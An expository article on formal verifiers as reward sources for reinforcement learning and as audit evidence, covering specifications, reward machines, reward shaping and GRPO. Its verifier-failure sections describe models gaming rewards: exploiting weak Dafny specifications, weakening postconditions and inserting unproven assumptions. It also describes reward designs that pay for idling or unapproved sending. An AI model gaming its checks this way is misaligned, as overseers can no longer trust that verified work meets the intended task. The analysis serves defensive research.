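# Formal verifiers as reward sources in policy optimisation and as audit evidence

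## What a formal verifier establishes and how its output is used

A formal verifier is a program that takes a description of a system and a precisely worded requirement, and checks by proof rather than testing whether the system meets the requirement. Engineers have long used formal verifiers on circuits, device drivers and security-critical software. More recently, machine-learning researchers have used them to reward models that write programs or choose actions, giving a higher score when the verifier accepts the result. The verifier's output could also serve as evidence in an audit, where someone examines a deployed system and must report a justified finding.

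Suppose an office assistant built on a language model drafts messages to customers and may send one only after a human reviewer has approved it. A specification is a formal version of such a rule, exact enough for a machine to evaluate. Temporal logic, a family of logics for the order of events, has an "until" operator that can nearly express this rule as $\neg\mathit{send}\ U\ \mathit{approve}$, or "no sending until approval". *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) defines a run as satisfying $\varphi\ U\ \psi$ if $\psi$ holds at some point and $\varphi$ holds at every point before it. The formula therefore forbids early sending, but it also requires that an approval eventually arrives, which the office's rule does not. If the reviewer never answers and the assistant correctly sends nothing, the run violates the formula. The usual repair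 is a weaker "until" that also accepts runs in which no message is ever sent. A verifier will not catch this kind of mistake, because it checks only the formula it is given.

The verifier also needs an environment model, a formal description of the assistant's surroundings. Here it might include a reviewer who can approve, refuse or fail to reply, and a mail server that is sometimes down. The verifier uses these inputs to produce a yes or no verdict. A no usually comes with a counterexample, a concrete run that breaks the rule. For example, the assistant requests approval, the request times out, the retry code treats the timeout as approval, and the message is sent. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) describe the procedure this way in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* and add that some tools attach a proof to a yes.

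Every result therefore has the same form,

$$E, C \models S,$$

which reads "system $C$, placed in environment model $E$, satisfies specification $S$". Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, uses this form with different letters and explains that writing $E$ down makes the assumptions about the surroundings explicit. For a sorting function $E$ may be no more than the set of permitted inputs. For a car it includes traffic, roads and pedestrians. The phrase "formally verified agent", with no $E$ and no $S$ attached, has no definite meaning.

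### Programs, runs and policies

The letter $C$ can stand for quite different things, and much confusion about verified AI comes from mixing them up.

A formal verifier often checks a single artefact, such as a program. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give the example of a Dafny method `Find` that looks for a value $x$ in an array and returns a position $i$. Its specification consists of three postconditions, conditions that must hold when the method returns: $i$ lies between zero and the array's length; if $i$ is less than the length, the element at $i$ equals $x$; and no element before $i$ equals $x$. The Dafny verifier turns the program and specification into proof obligations, logical conditions that together imply correctness, and passes them to an automatic solver. The programmer usually has to add annotations such as loop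 invariants, facts that stay true on each pass through a loop. If the solver proves every obligation, the postconditions hold for all arrays and all values of $x$. Otherwise the tool reports a failure. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) models a program verifier as a function that returns either a tick or an input state from which the program cannot establish its postcondition.

A verifier can also check one recorded run. *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019), a European working group's report on runtime verification, distinguishes runtime verification, which checks a single execution, from model checking, which considers all possible ones. Because the system continues after the record ends, "true" and "false" are not enough, and Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, adds "?" as a third verdict. Under the weak form of the office rule, the monitor outputs "?" until either a message or an approval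 occurs. If a message goes out first, it outputs "false". If an approval arrives first, it outputs "true", since one approval permanently satisfies the formula. Suppose the office tightens the rule so that each message needs its own approval. Then, as long as the assistant can still send messages, the monitor can never output "true" from a finite record, because the next message may go out unapproved. A log without violations therefore shows only that none has occurred so far.

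Monitors can also act before an event. Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, checks each tool call an agent proposes against the trace of earlier calls and makes the agent try again if the call would break a rule. One rule lets a retail agent read an order only if it has successfully looked up the customer by e-mail and the order exists and belongs to that customer. A rule about sequence alone would let a customer identify himself truthfully and then read a stranger's order. On a customer-service benchmark, conformance to the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 100% figure applies only to the agent with the checker attached, since the checker does not make the underlying model more reliable.

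The most ambitious target for verification is the policy itself, the rule by which an agent picks an action in each state. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) verified the policies of small open-source language models playing small games. They modelled each game as a Markov decision process, which lists the states, the available actions and the probability of each next state. Their tool turns a state into a prompt, sends it to the language model and parses the reply into an action, repeating this for every state that the chosen actions can reach. The model checker Storm then uses the resulting states and transitions to compute the probability that the language model's play satisfies the specification. In a taxi game, three of the five language models ran out of fuel with probability 1.

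This is a verdict on a language model's behaviour, but it covers only a specific combination of prompt template, model and parser, so a new template makes a new $C$. The verification also required a fixed random seed, no memory of earlier states, and a small state space. An assistant that reads a long e-mail thread before it acts is far outside those limits.

Most current work on verified code certifies artefacts, and a proof about each program that a language model writes is not a proof about the language model. Gross had language models write the weights of small policy networks, and Storm checked every network that the pipeline returned. In one run with a fuel-reserve requirement, an edit raised the network's agreement with a set of optimal actions to 98.4% but broke the requirement. Storm reported the violation, and the language model repaired the network in the next round. The guarantee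 applies only to the returned network and does not extend to other networks the same language model may write later.

The gap is even clearer in *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), which describes training a model to write Rust programs for the verifier Verus. Every accepted program provably meets its specification, but with one attempt per problem on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the trained model produced an acceptable program only 36.78% of the time. An auditor who reads "all outputs formally verified" should ask how many attempts the verifier rejected and what happens when the model is deployed without it.

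### From verdict to training signal

Reinforcement learning improves a policy through trial and reward. For a language model, the policy is the network that assigns probabilities to possible outputs given a prompt, and the reward is a number attached to each output. Policy-gradient methods adjust the network's weights to increase the expected reward, so outputs that score above a baseline become more probable and the others less probable.

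Older methods train a second network, the critic, to supply the baseline. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does without one. It samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same task and compares them with one another. As *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR* (2026) sets it out, output $i$ with reward $r_i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

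and the update then raises or lowers the output's probability accordingly, within limits that keep any one step small. According to *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), developers have used GRPO both for the general reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and for a prover that writes formal mathematics, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a verified program and the verifier accepts two, with a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted program gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If only one had passed, its advantage would have been about 2.65, so each success has a larger effect on the update when successes are rarer. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero, as *RePO* (2025) points out, and the model learns nothing from the task. A proof that is one step short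 then counts the same as a program that does not compile. Researchers therefore build graded scores from the proof obligations that do succeed. For agents that act over many steps, they can use a reward machine, which is a finite-state machine that reads events from a run and gives rewards along the way.

A specification also stops being a strict requirement when it is turned into a reward. Gross gives the example of requiring a robot to reach its goal without a collision with probability at least 0.99. A reward function can penalise collisions, but it only trades them off against progress, so the bound still needs to be checked after training.

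### How tests, learned reward models and verifiers fail

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim about its input. It is complete if it accepts every correct output. Wilf and colleagues rely on Verus being sound and concede that it is not complete. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can settle a non-trivial question about the behaviour of every possible program, so a sound verifier that always gives an answer must reject some correct programs.

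Under GRPO, a correct program that the verifier cannot prove scores below the group's mean whenever another attempt passes, and the update pushes the model away from it. Wilf and colleagues avoided GRPO for this reason and fine-tuned only on accepted programs. Defects in a verifier can make it unsound, and they also cause false rejections. Losavio, Paganoni and Furia (2025), in *Model-Based Testing of an Intermediate Verifier Using Executable Operational Semantics*, fed three million random programs to Boogie, the verifier underneath Dafny, and found 65,332 cases, about 2%, that pointed to spurious failures.

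Unit tests have the opposite weakness. They run a program only on chosen inputs, so a wrong program passes if it fails only on other inputs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) adds that these errors are persistent, because the same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time the model produces it. A popular way of handling unreliable rewards instead treats the errors as random noise. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, assigns one probability to accepting a wrong answer and another to rejecting a right one, and corrects the training update accordingly. Random errors tend to average out over training, but a policy that finds a wrong program the tests accept is rewarded every time it produces that program.

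Learned reward models are networks trained to predict whether an output is good. They can score any output without test cases, but they only approximate correctness. Ma and colleagues warn that a policy optimised against one drifts toward outputs that score well without being correct. More training can therefore make the score less informative, a problem that *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on verifier errors, calls over-optimisation.

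A sound program verifier avoids both problems in their usual form because it covers every permitted input and its verdict does not rest on a learned estimate. The specification can still differ from the intended task, however. *Checking the Checkers* defines a false positive as a reward for an output that the designer's intended reward would reject, and notes that the intended reward is itself a choice. A formal verifier's false-positive rate depends on that choice. Soundness makes the rate zero when outputs are judged against the specification, but it can take any value when they are judged against the intended task. An accepted error is an output that the verifier accepts even though it fails the intended task.

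Without the third postcondition of `Find`, the verifier would accept a program that ignores the array's contents and always returns the array's length, because that position is within the allowed range and the condition on the element found never applies. Like a weak test, the weak specification would accept this wrong program every time. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, found that GRPO training on Dafny problems raised the verified reward from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because the models exploited weak specifications instead of implementing the intended solutions.

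A policy that can edit the whole file can also create its own loopholes. According to Ma and colleagues, it can weaken a postcondition until it is trivially true, strengthen a precondition until it excludes the difficult inputs, or insert an assumption that the solver accepts without proof. The verifier's result is still correct, but it no longer applies to the original problem. Their remedy is an integrity check, which confirms that the specification is unchanged and that the program does not assume anything it had to prove.

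### What the verdict leaves to the auditor

An integrity check protects a specification from being changed, but does not establish that it was the right one to write. In the frozen-lake game used in experiments by Gross and colleagues, an agent must cross slippery ice to a goal, but the specification covers only the probability of falling into the water. A policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning falls in with probability 0.18, and the policies of four of the five language models do so with probability 0.96 or more. The fifth, a Mistral model, has a probability of 0, which makes its policy the best in the comparison by this specification. However, that policy can reach only four states, and the goal is at least six moves from the start, so the agent never gets there.

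The environment model needs the same scrutiny. *Sciduction* (2012), a paper on verification and synthesis, warns that bugs can escape detection when this model is wrong. Seshia and colleagues note that engineers often build models that allow more behaviours than the real environment has. If a rule must hold on every run, a proof using such a model also applies to the real environment, though the verifier may raise false alarms. Leaving out a real behaviour is more dangerous because the proof doesn't cover it. For example, suppose the office's model lets only the reviewer create an approval, but the deployed assistant has a tool that can write to the approval field. Unapproved messages can then go out even though the proof is valid.

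Wing observes that traditional verification has to assume that the environment model $E$ and the specification are correct. An auditor cannot simply assume this, and so has to check, for any verdict, whether the specification rules out everything that must be ruled out for the finding to hold, and whether $E$ includes the conditions the deployed system will meet.

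## Compiling a specification into a reward machine

A reward machine can give rewards during a run because its state tracks how much of the specification the agent has met. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) set out the standard construction in *Reward Machines*. They argue that since somebody has to program the reward function in most applications, there is little reason to hide its structure from the learning algorithm.

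Engineers can draw a reward machine by hand or compile it from a specification. To compile one, they choose the events that matter, write the labelling function that detects them, state the requirement in temporal logic, translate the formula into an automaton and attach rewards to it. They then train the policy on pairs of an environment state and a machine state.

### From the office rule to an automaton

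The office rule forbids sending until approval, so it involves two events, *approve* and *send*. After each step of a run, the labelling function outputs which of them occurred. It might output *approve* when the review system returns an approval for the current draft, and *send* when the mail server accepts a message. The rest of the procedure treats these labels as correct, so an error in the labelling function carries over into the reward.

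The rule on its own does not ask for any message. An assistant that obtains an approval and then does nothing satisfies it. For training, the designer therefore adds the task itself:

$$(\neg\mathit{send}\ U\ \mathit{approve}) \wedge F\,\mathit{send},$$

where $F$ means "at some point in the run". The addition also makes the weaker "until" unnecessary, since every run that satisfies the new formula contains a message, and a permitted message needs an approval anyway.

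Training episodes end, so the designer interprets the formula in finite-trace temporal logic, which has the same operators but evaluates them on finite runs. $F\,\mathit{send}$ is then false if the run ends before a message goes out. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) interprets safety rules for an agent's plan the same way, since a plan is a finite sequence of actions.

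Translating the formula into an automaton means working out, after each step, what the rest of the run must still satisfy. At the start this is the whole formula, and a step with neither event leaves it unchanged. When *approve* occurs, the "until" part becomes true and only $F\,\mathit{send}$ remains. A subsequent *send* completes the formula. If *send* occurs before *approve*, the formula is false whatever happens next. These four situations become the states of a deterministic finite automaton: *waiting*, *approved*, *done* and *violated*. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) describes the simplest way to attach rewards, which gives 1 in the accepting state, here *done*, and 0 in the others.

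The English rule is vague about what happens when the labelling function reports both events in a single step. Under the translation, both halves of the formula become true and the automaton moves directly from *waiting* to *done*. If the labelling function checks the logs once a minute, the automaton could therefore accept a message sent thirty seconds before its approval. The designer can shorten the step, or change the formula to forbid sending a message in the same step as its approval.

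A run that ends in either *waiting* or *violated* returns 0. While an approval might still come, the assistant does better to hold back the message, because it can still earn the reward of 1. After a final refusal, that reward is out of reach, so sending an unapproved message does not lower the assistant's return. A penalty for entering *violated* would fix this, but the formula does not determine how large the penalty should be.

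### Why the policy needs the machine's state

Toro Icarte and colleagues define a simple reward machine over a set of events $P$ as a tuple

$$\langle U, u_0, T, \delta_u, \delta_r\rangle .$$

$U$ is a finite set of states, $u_0$ is the initial state, and $T$ is a set of terminal states. The function $\delta_u: U \times 2^P \to U \cup T$ gives the next state from the current state and the set of events that just occurred, and $\delta_r: U \times 2^P \to \mathbb{R}$ gives the reward. In the office machine, $U$ contains *waiting* and *approved*, $T$ contains *done* and *violated*, and $\delta_r$ is 1 on any move into *done* and 0 otherwise. A more general version attaches a reward function to each machine state, so the reward can also depend on details of the environment, such as how much force a robot applies to its joints.

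Standard reinforcement learning assumes a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The office reward also depends on earlier steps. In two runs, the assistant may send the same draft from the same screen, but a reviewer may have approved the draft earlier in only one of them. The reward should be 1 in the run with approval and 0 in the other, and no function of the current step alone can give both.

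Pairing the two kinds of state solves the problem. The agent now acts in a larger decision process whose states are pairs $\langle s, u\rangle$ of an environment state and a machine state. If $p$ is the original transition probability and $L$ the labelling function, then for every non-terminal $u$

$$p'(\langle s',u'\rangle \mid \langle s,u\rangle, a) = \begin{cases} p(s'\mid s,a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s,a,s')),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

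The machine state $u$ records everything about the past that affects the reward. In the office example, this is whether an approval has arrived. The next machine state depends only on the current one and the events of the current step. The reward and the next pair of environment and machine states therefore depend only on the current pair and the action, so the process over these pairs is Markovian. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that every policy has the same expected return in this process as in the original environment with the machine attached. An algorithm guaranteed to find optimal policies in ordinary Markov decision processes will therefore find them here too.

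The trained policy takes $u$ as an input, so the labelling function and the machine have to run alongside the assistant when the office deploys it. These three form $C$, the system about which a verifier could prove something.

*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) tested what happens if the agent cannot observe the machine's state. The agent moved around a grid of letters and had to visit them in a fixed order. An earlier framework, RMLGym, computed rewards from a monitor but did not show the agent the monitor's state, so the agent could not tell whether stepping onto the letter C would bring it closer to a reward or end in failure. Over 1,000 training episodes, the agent in that framework did not learn the task reliably. An agent that could observe the monitor's state did learn it reliably, even when the experimenters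 removed all intermediate rewards.

An explicit machine also lets the algorithm learn more from each step, through a method Toro Icarte and colleagues call counterfactual experiences. Suppose the assistant sends a message in *waiting* and violates the rule. By the machine's definition, the same action in *approved* would have earned 1, so the algorithm can learn from both cases after trying only one. The method needs an algorithm that can learn from actions its own policy did not take, such as Q-learning, which estimates the return of each action in each state. With Q-learning on a finite set of pairs, the method still converges to an optimal policy.

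Counterfactual experiences can greatly improve learning. In one experiment, a simulated running robot had to shuttle between two points. It completed about nine laps per episode by the end of training with counterfactual experiences, while the same learning algorithm without them had found nothing better than random movement after 30 million steps. The method needs more computation because each step produces one update per machine state.

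### Partial credit that leaves the best policy unchanged

The office machine pays 1 for an approved message and nothing before that. An agent that explores at random may take a long time to find the reward, so it would help to give some credit for the approval. Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, does this without changing which policies are optimal. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi$, its potential, and replaces the reward $r$ with

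$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(\text{next state}) - \Phi(\text{current state}),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and let the potential be 0.5 in *approved* and 0 in the other three states. If at most one event occurs per step, the machine then gives these rewards:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Plain reward | Shaped reward |
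|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | none | waiting | 0 | 0 |
| waiting | approve | approved | 0 | 0.45 |
| waiting | send | violated | 0 | 0 |
| approved | no message | approved | 0 | −0.05 |
| approved | send | done | 1 | 0.50 |

Suppose the approval comes on the first step and the assistant sends the message on the second. The shaped return is $0.45 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.9$. The plain return is also 0.9, because the single reward of 1 comes on the second step and is discounted once. If the assistant instead idles forever after the approval, it loses 0.05 on every later step. The discounted losses add up to 0.45, which brings the shaped return to 0, the same as without shaping.

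The totals agree because the added terms cancel along the run. Over $n$ steps,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The term $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for every policy with the same starting state. The term $\gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n)$ is 0 if the run ends in a terminal state with potential 0, and it shrinks towards 0 if the run never ends. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so their ranking does not change.

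A plain bonus of 0.45 for the approval has no later term to cancel it. The idle assistant keeps its 0.45, a third of the 1.35 that a finished job now returns, so it is rewarded for unfinished work. The problem becomes worse if editing an approved draft returns the machine to *waiting*. An assistant that repeatedly obtains an approval, edits the draft and asks again collects the bonus on every second step, for a total of $0.45/(1-0.81) \approx 2.37$, so its best policy is never to send anything. With the potential, the edit gives a reward of $-0.5$, and the round trip is worth $0.45 - 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0$.

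The cancellation fails if training code ends an episode at a time limit and ignores the potential at that point. An assistant whose episode stops right after the approval would keep the full 0.45. The code has to set the potential to 0 at the cut-off to remove this unearned credit.

Potential-based shaping also does not help GRPO in the form described earlier, where each output receives one reward for the whole run. If that reward is the shaped return, the added terms cancel before the algorithm compares the outputs. Eight failed attempts still score 0 each, even if five of them obtained an approval and three did not. Shaping helps only algorithms that learn from the rewards of individual steps, such as Q-learning or methods with a critic.

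Toro Icarte and colleagues also propose computing the potentials automatically. They treat the machine as a small decision problem in which the agent can pick the events freely, solve it for the value of each state, and use the negative of that value as the potential. In their example, which resembles the office rule, a robot must fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on a decoration. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot earns 0.09 per step for idling before it has the coffee and 0.1 per step afterwards. If it breaks a decoration, it immediately earns 0.9 before it has the coffee or 1.0 afterwards.

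The totals are still correct, because the shaping raises every return from the start by exactly 0.9. Breaking a decoration on the first step returns 0.9, idling forever also returns 0.9, and fetching and delivering the coffee in two steps returns 1.8. But the reward for breaking a decoration comes immediately, so a robot that has not yet found the office may try it often. Giving bad endings a lower potential would break the guarantee, which holds only if all terminal states have the same potential. In the experiments, this automatic shaping sped up Q-learning in gridworlds but did not help in domains with continuous states.

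### Where rewards and temporal logic come apart

Shaping preserves the policy that maximises the discounted reward, but that policy may not be the one most likely to satisfy the specification. Suppose the reviewer sends an ambiguous reply that turns out to be an approval half the time. If the assistant sends the message at once, its expected return is 0.5. If it asks again, it is certain to get an approval, but the message goes out $k$ steps later and the return is only $0.9^k$, which is less than 0.5 when $k$ is 7 or more. The best policy for this reward is then to send the message at once, which breaks the rule half the time. A penalty for violations or a discount factor closer to 1 moves the break-even point, but a longer delay or a smaller risk brings the problem back.

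*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that patrols four rooms and earns a reward for each completed round. A dangling electrical wire blocks the short route. The robot can go the long way or try to fix the wire, but the attempt disables the robot with probability 1/5. Attempting the repair gives a higher discounted reward, because the shorter rounds make up for the risk.

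The patrol has no natural end, and many safety rules, such as "never reveal a password" and "every complaint eventually gets an answer", also describe runs of unlimited length. The usual formal class for such requirements is the ω-regular class, which contains every requirement that can be expressed as a condition on which states of a finite automaton a run visits infinitely often and which only finitely often. It includes everything that can be written in ordinary linear temporal logic.

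Alur and colleagues proved in 2022 that no general translation from temporal-logic requirements to discounted rewards always preserves the optimal policies. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation*, use a two-state example to show that plain average rewards, which replace the discounted sum with the long-run average reward per step, also fall short. A car can stay where it is or drive to a petrol station and back, and the requirement is to visit the station exactly once. A car that makes one visit and then stays put forever has the same long-run average reward as a car that never visits, because a single trip doesn't change an infinite average. Whatever rewards the designer chooses, if the correct policy is optimal, then so is the policy that never visits the station.

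Memory solves this problem. A reward machine can distinguish no visits, one visit and more than one, and give a reward of 1 per step as long as the count is one. Le and colleagues prove that average-reward machines can do the same for every ω-regular requirement. Their machine follows an automaton for the requirement and identifies sets of state pairs in which the agent can stay forever and still satisfy the requirement. Once the agent is in such a set, the machine gives a reward of 1 per step.

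An agent can stay in the set and still fail to meet the requirement. If the agent must visit a certain state again and again, the set may contain another state where it can wait forever without going back. The machine therefore prescribes one action for each state in the set and stops giving reward if the agent takes a different one.

The general construction has two drawbacks. The machine has to store every transition the agent has seen, so its size can grow exponentially. It also reads environment states and actions directly, whereas the office machine needs to read only *approve* and *send*. Alur and colleagues had already shown that for some requirements of this kind, no machine that reads only events works. For infinite runs, then, engineers cannot in general compile a specification once and reuse the machine in a different environment.

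Hahn and colleagues instead use an ω-regular reward machine, which combines an acceptance condition with ordinary discounted rewards. The agent first maximises the probability of satisfying the requirement, here to keep patrolling forever, and uses the discounted reward only to choose among policies that do this equally well. Their robot kept away from the wire when trained this way.

Even a correct translation does not establish how long to train. A learning algorithm meets a common standard, "probably approximately correct", if one can bound in advance how many samples it needs for a chosen error and probability of failure, without knowing the environment's transition probabilities. Yang, Littman and Carbin proved that an algorithm meeting this standard exists for a temporal-logic formula only if a fixed number of steps always decides whether the formula is true. Alur and colleagues obtained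 a negative result for temporal logic in general and for long-run average rewards.

Suppose, for example, that one of the assistant's tools leaks a password with probability one in a million per use, and another tool never does. The two will almost certainly look the same after a thousand trials of each, but an assistant that uses the first tool forever will leak the password with probability 1. Whatever number of trials an algorithm plans in advance, a leak can be rare enough that it probably won't occur in any of them.

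Some options remain despite these results. Requiring the message to go out within 50 steps, rather than at any time in the future, moves the office formula into the learnable class. Prior knowledge of the environment can also help. And an algorithm can still reach the best policy eventually. Le and colleagues do this by solving a series of discounted problems, where the $k$-th problem has discount factor $1 - 1/k$ and the error shrinks as $k$ grows. They prove that, with probability 1, all the policies in the series are optimal from some point on. But that point can't be identified from the training run, so a claim about the final policy needs a separate check, such as model checking.

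### Degrees, counters and learned substitutes

Even when runs are finite, a machine that distinguishes only true from false may give too little information about progress. Adalat and Belardinelli replace the two truth values with numbers between 0 and 1. In their pole-balancing task, the event "balanced" has the value $(0.209 - |\text{angle}|)/0.209$ while the angle stays within 0.209, and 0 beyond that. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "eventually" the highest value so far, and "always" the lowest. The monitor stores these running values in registers and, at every step, gives a reward equal to the current value of the whole formula times a chosen weight.

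Adalat and Belardinelli compared this quantitative monitor with a true-or-false monitor and with hand-written rewards in twelve environments, using a separate measure of task completion hidden from the agent. In Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-link arm, average completion over training was 94.77% with the quantitative monitor and 4.84% with the true-or-false one. The quantitative monitor had the higher average in every environment except Frozen Lake, where it averaged 58.96% and the true-or-false monitor 62.16%. They point out that a distance measure can mislead in small gridworlds because it ignores obstacles. Hand-written rewards had the highest average in nine environments, so the quantitative monitor is more an improvement on sparse true-or-false verdicts than a replacement for careful reward design.

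These rewards are not potential-based, and later steps don't subtract them. If an episode ends when the agent succeeds, an agent that stays at a value of 0.9 can collect more reward than one that finishes. After the agent violates a safety formula, the monitor gives a fixed reward of zero or less for the rest of the run and blocks the rewards from all other formulas. The agent keeps what it earned before the violation, so if the fixed reward is zero, it loses little reward by violating the formula near the end of an episode.

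A finite reward machine also cannot keep an unlimited count. Suppose the office lets the reviewer approve several messages in advance, and the assistant must never send more messages than it has approvals. The machine then needs one state for each possible number of unused approvals. This is easy with a cap of twenty, but without a cap the machine would need infinitely many states.

Donnelly and colleagues therefore build reward machines in the Runtime Monitoring Language, which can store values in variables. In their main experiment, a letter on the grid shows the agent a number $N$, and the agent must later visit another letter $N$ times. The agent learned the task for every $N$ up to 10. With counting reward automata, a rival design, it failed above 3, but only because the experimenters had defined that design's events for values up to 3, a limit they call arbitrary. The comparison is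 therefore about the effort of writing specifications and does not show that either design learns better. For values up to 3, the agent learned faster with counting reward automata than with the new design when the automata used counterfactual experiences.

The new design does save effort when a task's next step depends on whether a count has reached a threshold $M$. It needs a constant number of branches, while the older designs need a number that grows with $M$. But its set of machine states can be infinite, and the usual convergence guarantees then no longer apply. The experiments avoided this by keeping the counts small.

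Automata can also become too large to build. Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026) note in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* that the computation needed to translate a temporal-logic formula can, in the worst case, grow double-exponentially with the number of events. They skip the translation and train a second network, the predictor, to estimate from the run so far whether the agent will satisfy the specification. The policy receives the predictor's internal features in place of a machine state.

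They prove that these features can stand in for the machine state if the predictor's error is at most some $\epsilon$ and any two machine states differ by more than $4\epsilon$ in the probability of eventual success. The second condition can easily fail early in training. An assistant that never sends anything has a success probability of 0 in both *waiting* and *approved*, so even perfect predictions would be identical for the two states. A learned substitute also leaves engineers without an explicit machine to compare with the specification.

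### Machines written by language models

In the methods described so far, a person chooses the events and writes the formula or the machine. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as GPT-4o, for most of this work. One model receives a written task description and an image of the environment, then drafts the machine, the Python code of the labelling function and a short instruction for each machine state. A second model criticises the draft, and the two repeat this for several rounds. A person can approve or correct the result but does not have to.

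The policy receives an embedding of the machine state's instruction rather than the bare state. An embedding is a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings have similar embeddings. An agent that has learned to "pick up a blue key" in one task can therefore reuse the skill when another machine contains a similar instruction.

In three long gridworld tasks with rewards only at the end, the agent with the generated reward machines achieved a near-perfect reward, while the other agents compared learned nothing. In a 3D world modelled on Minecraft, it consistently gathered wood, stone and iron and then mined a diamond, while the same algorithm without the machine made hardly any progress. Each result is an average over only three training runs, but the differences are large.

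Success in these tasks can be measured independently of the generated machine. If the machine is wrong, the agent probably won't find the diamond, and the experimenters will notice. The office rule has no such check, so if a language model writes labelling code that treats a timeout as an approval, the assistant can learn to send unapproved messages and still earn the full reward.

How often language models make such mistakes is uncertain. Creus Castanver and colleagues had open-source models generate machines for 1,000 tasks, but another language model judged whether the machines were correct. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning. That figure may not apply to reward machines, because PDDL is not temporal logic and the result comes from a single benchmark.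 It is still a good reason to have a person read the generated machine and its labelling code, which would take a few minutes for the office rule.

*GLARE* (2026) uses automata to reward language-model agents trained with GRPO on long tasks. The method extracts events from the agent's runs, turns them into symbols, writes temporal-logic formulas over the symbols and compiles the formulas into deterministic automata. The agent then earns rewards during a run as it progresses through an automaton. A common alternative is to have a language model grade the whole transcript, which takes a lot of compute and can produce inconsistent scores on long runs. An automaton always gives the same score to the same sequence of events. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of text-based household tasks, *GLARE* reports a success rate 12.1% above plain GRPO and 8.1% above language-model judges, using 15% as much compute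 as the judges.

Since potential-based shaping of a whole run's return does not help GRPO, a designer must either assign credit to individual steps or accept that partial credit may change which policy is best. *GLARE* builds its formulas from events in the agent's own runs, so a high reward shows progress on the task as the method describes it, but not that the agent followed a rule the office had set beforehand.

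## Turning a prover's pass or fail into a graded reward

A model that has to write a program together with its proof fails most of its early attempts at hard tasks, and GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of attempts. Suppose the model makes four attempts at one program. The first leaves one proof obligation open, the next two leave several open, and the last does not compile. A binary reward gives all four attempts 0, so every advantage is 0. A graded score might instead give them 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.29. The advantages are then about 1.37, 0.34, −0.34 and −1.37, and the update moves the policy towards the nearly finished program even though the verifier rejected all four.

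Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores, so scores of 0.08, 0.05, 0.03 and 0 give the same advantages as scores ten times as large. In a group with no successes, even a tiny amount of partial credit therefore determines the whole update. If the scores rank two failures in the wrong order, they push the policy in the wrong direction at full strength, so the order of the scores matters more than their size.

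### Counting satisfied specifications

When a system must meet several specifications, the simplest graded score is the number it meets. *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) used this count to train Llama2-7B, a small open language model, to write driving instructions. The language model listed the steps of a task, such as turning right at a traffic light, and then, given a second prompt, rephrased them in a fixed vocabulary of observations and actions. A parser turned the rephrased steps into a controller, a finite-state machine that reads what the car observes and outputs *stop*, *turn left*, *turn right* or *go straight*. The researchers supplied environment models of several kinds of junction, and the model checker NuSMV checked each controller in its environment model against 15 temporal-logic formulas.

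The model checker, NuSMV, found errors that a human reader could easily miss. Before training, the instructions for a right turn were to look for traffic from the left, then look for pedestrians on the right, and then turn. NuSMV returned a run in which the light goes back to red and a car arrives from the left while the controller is still dealing with pedestrians. The controller then turns without looking again.

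The researchers trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes two answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. They preferred the answer whose controller satisfied more specifications, so two faulty controllers could still form a useful pair. After training on about 3,000 pairs, the share of satisfied specifications had risen from 60% to over 90%.

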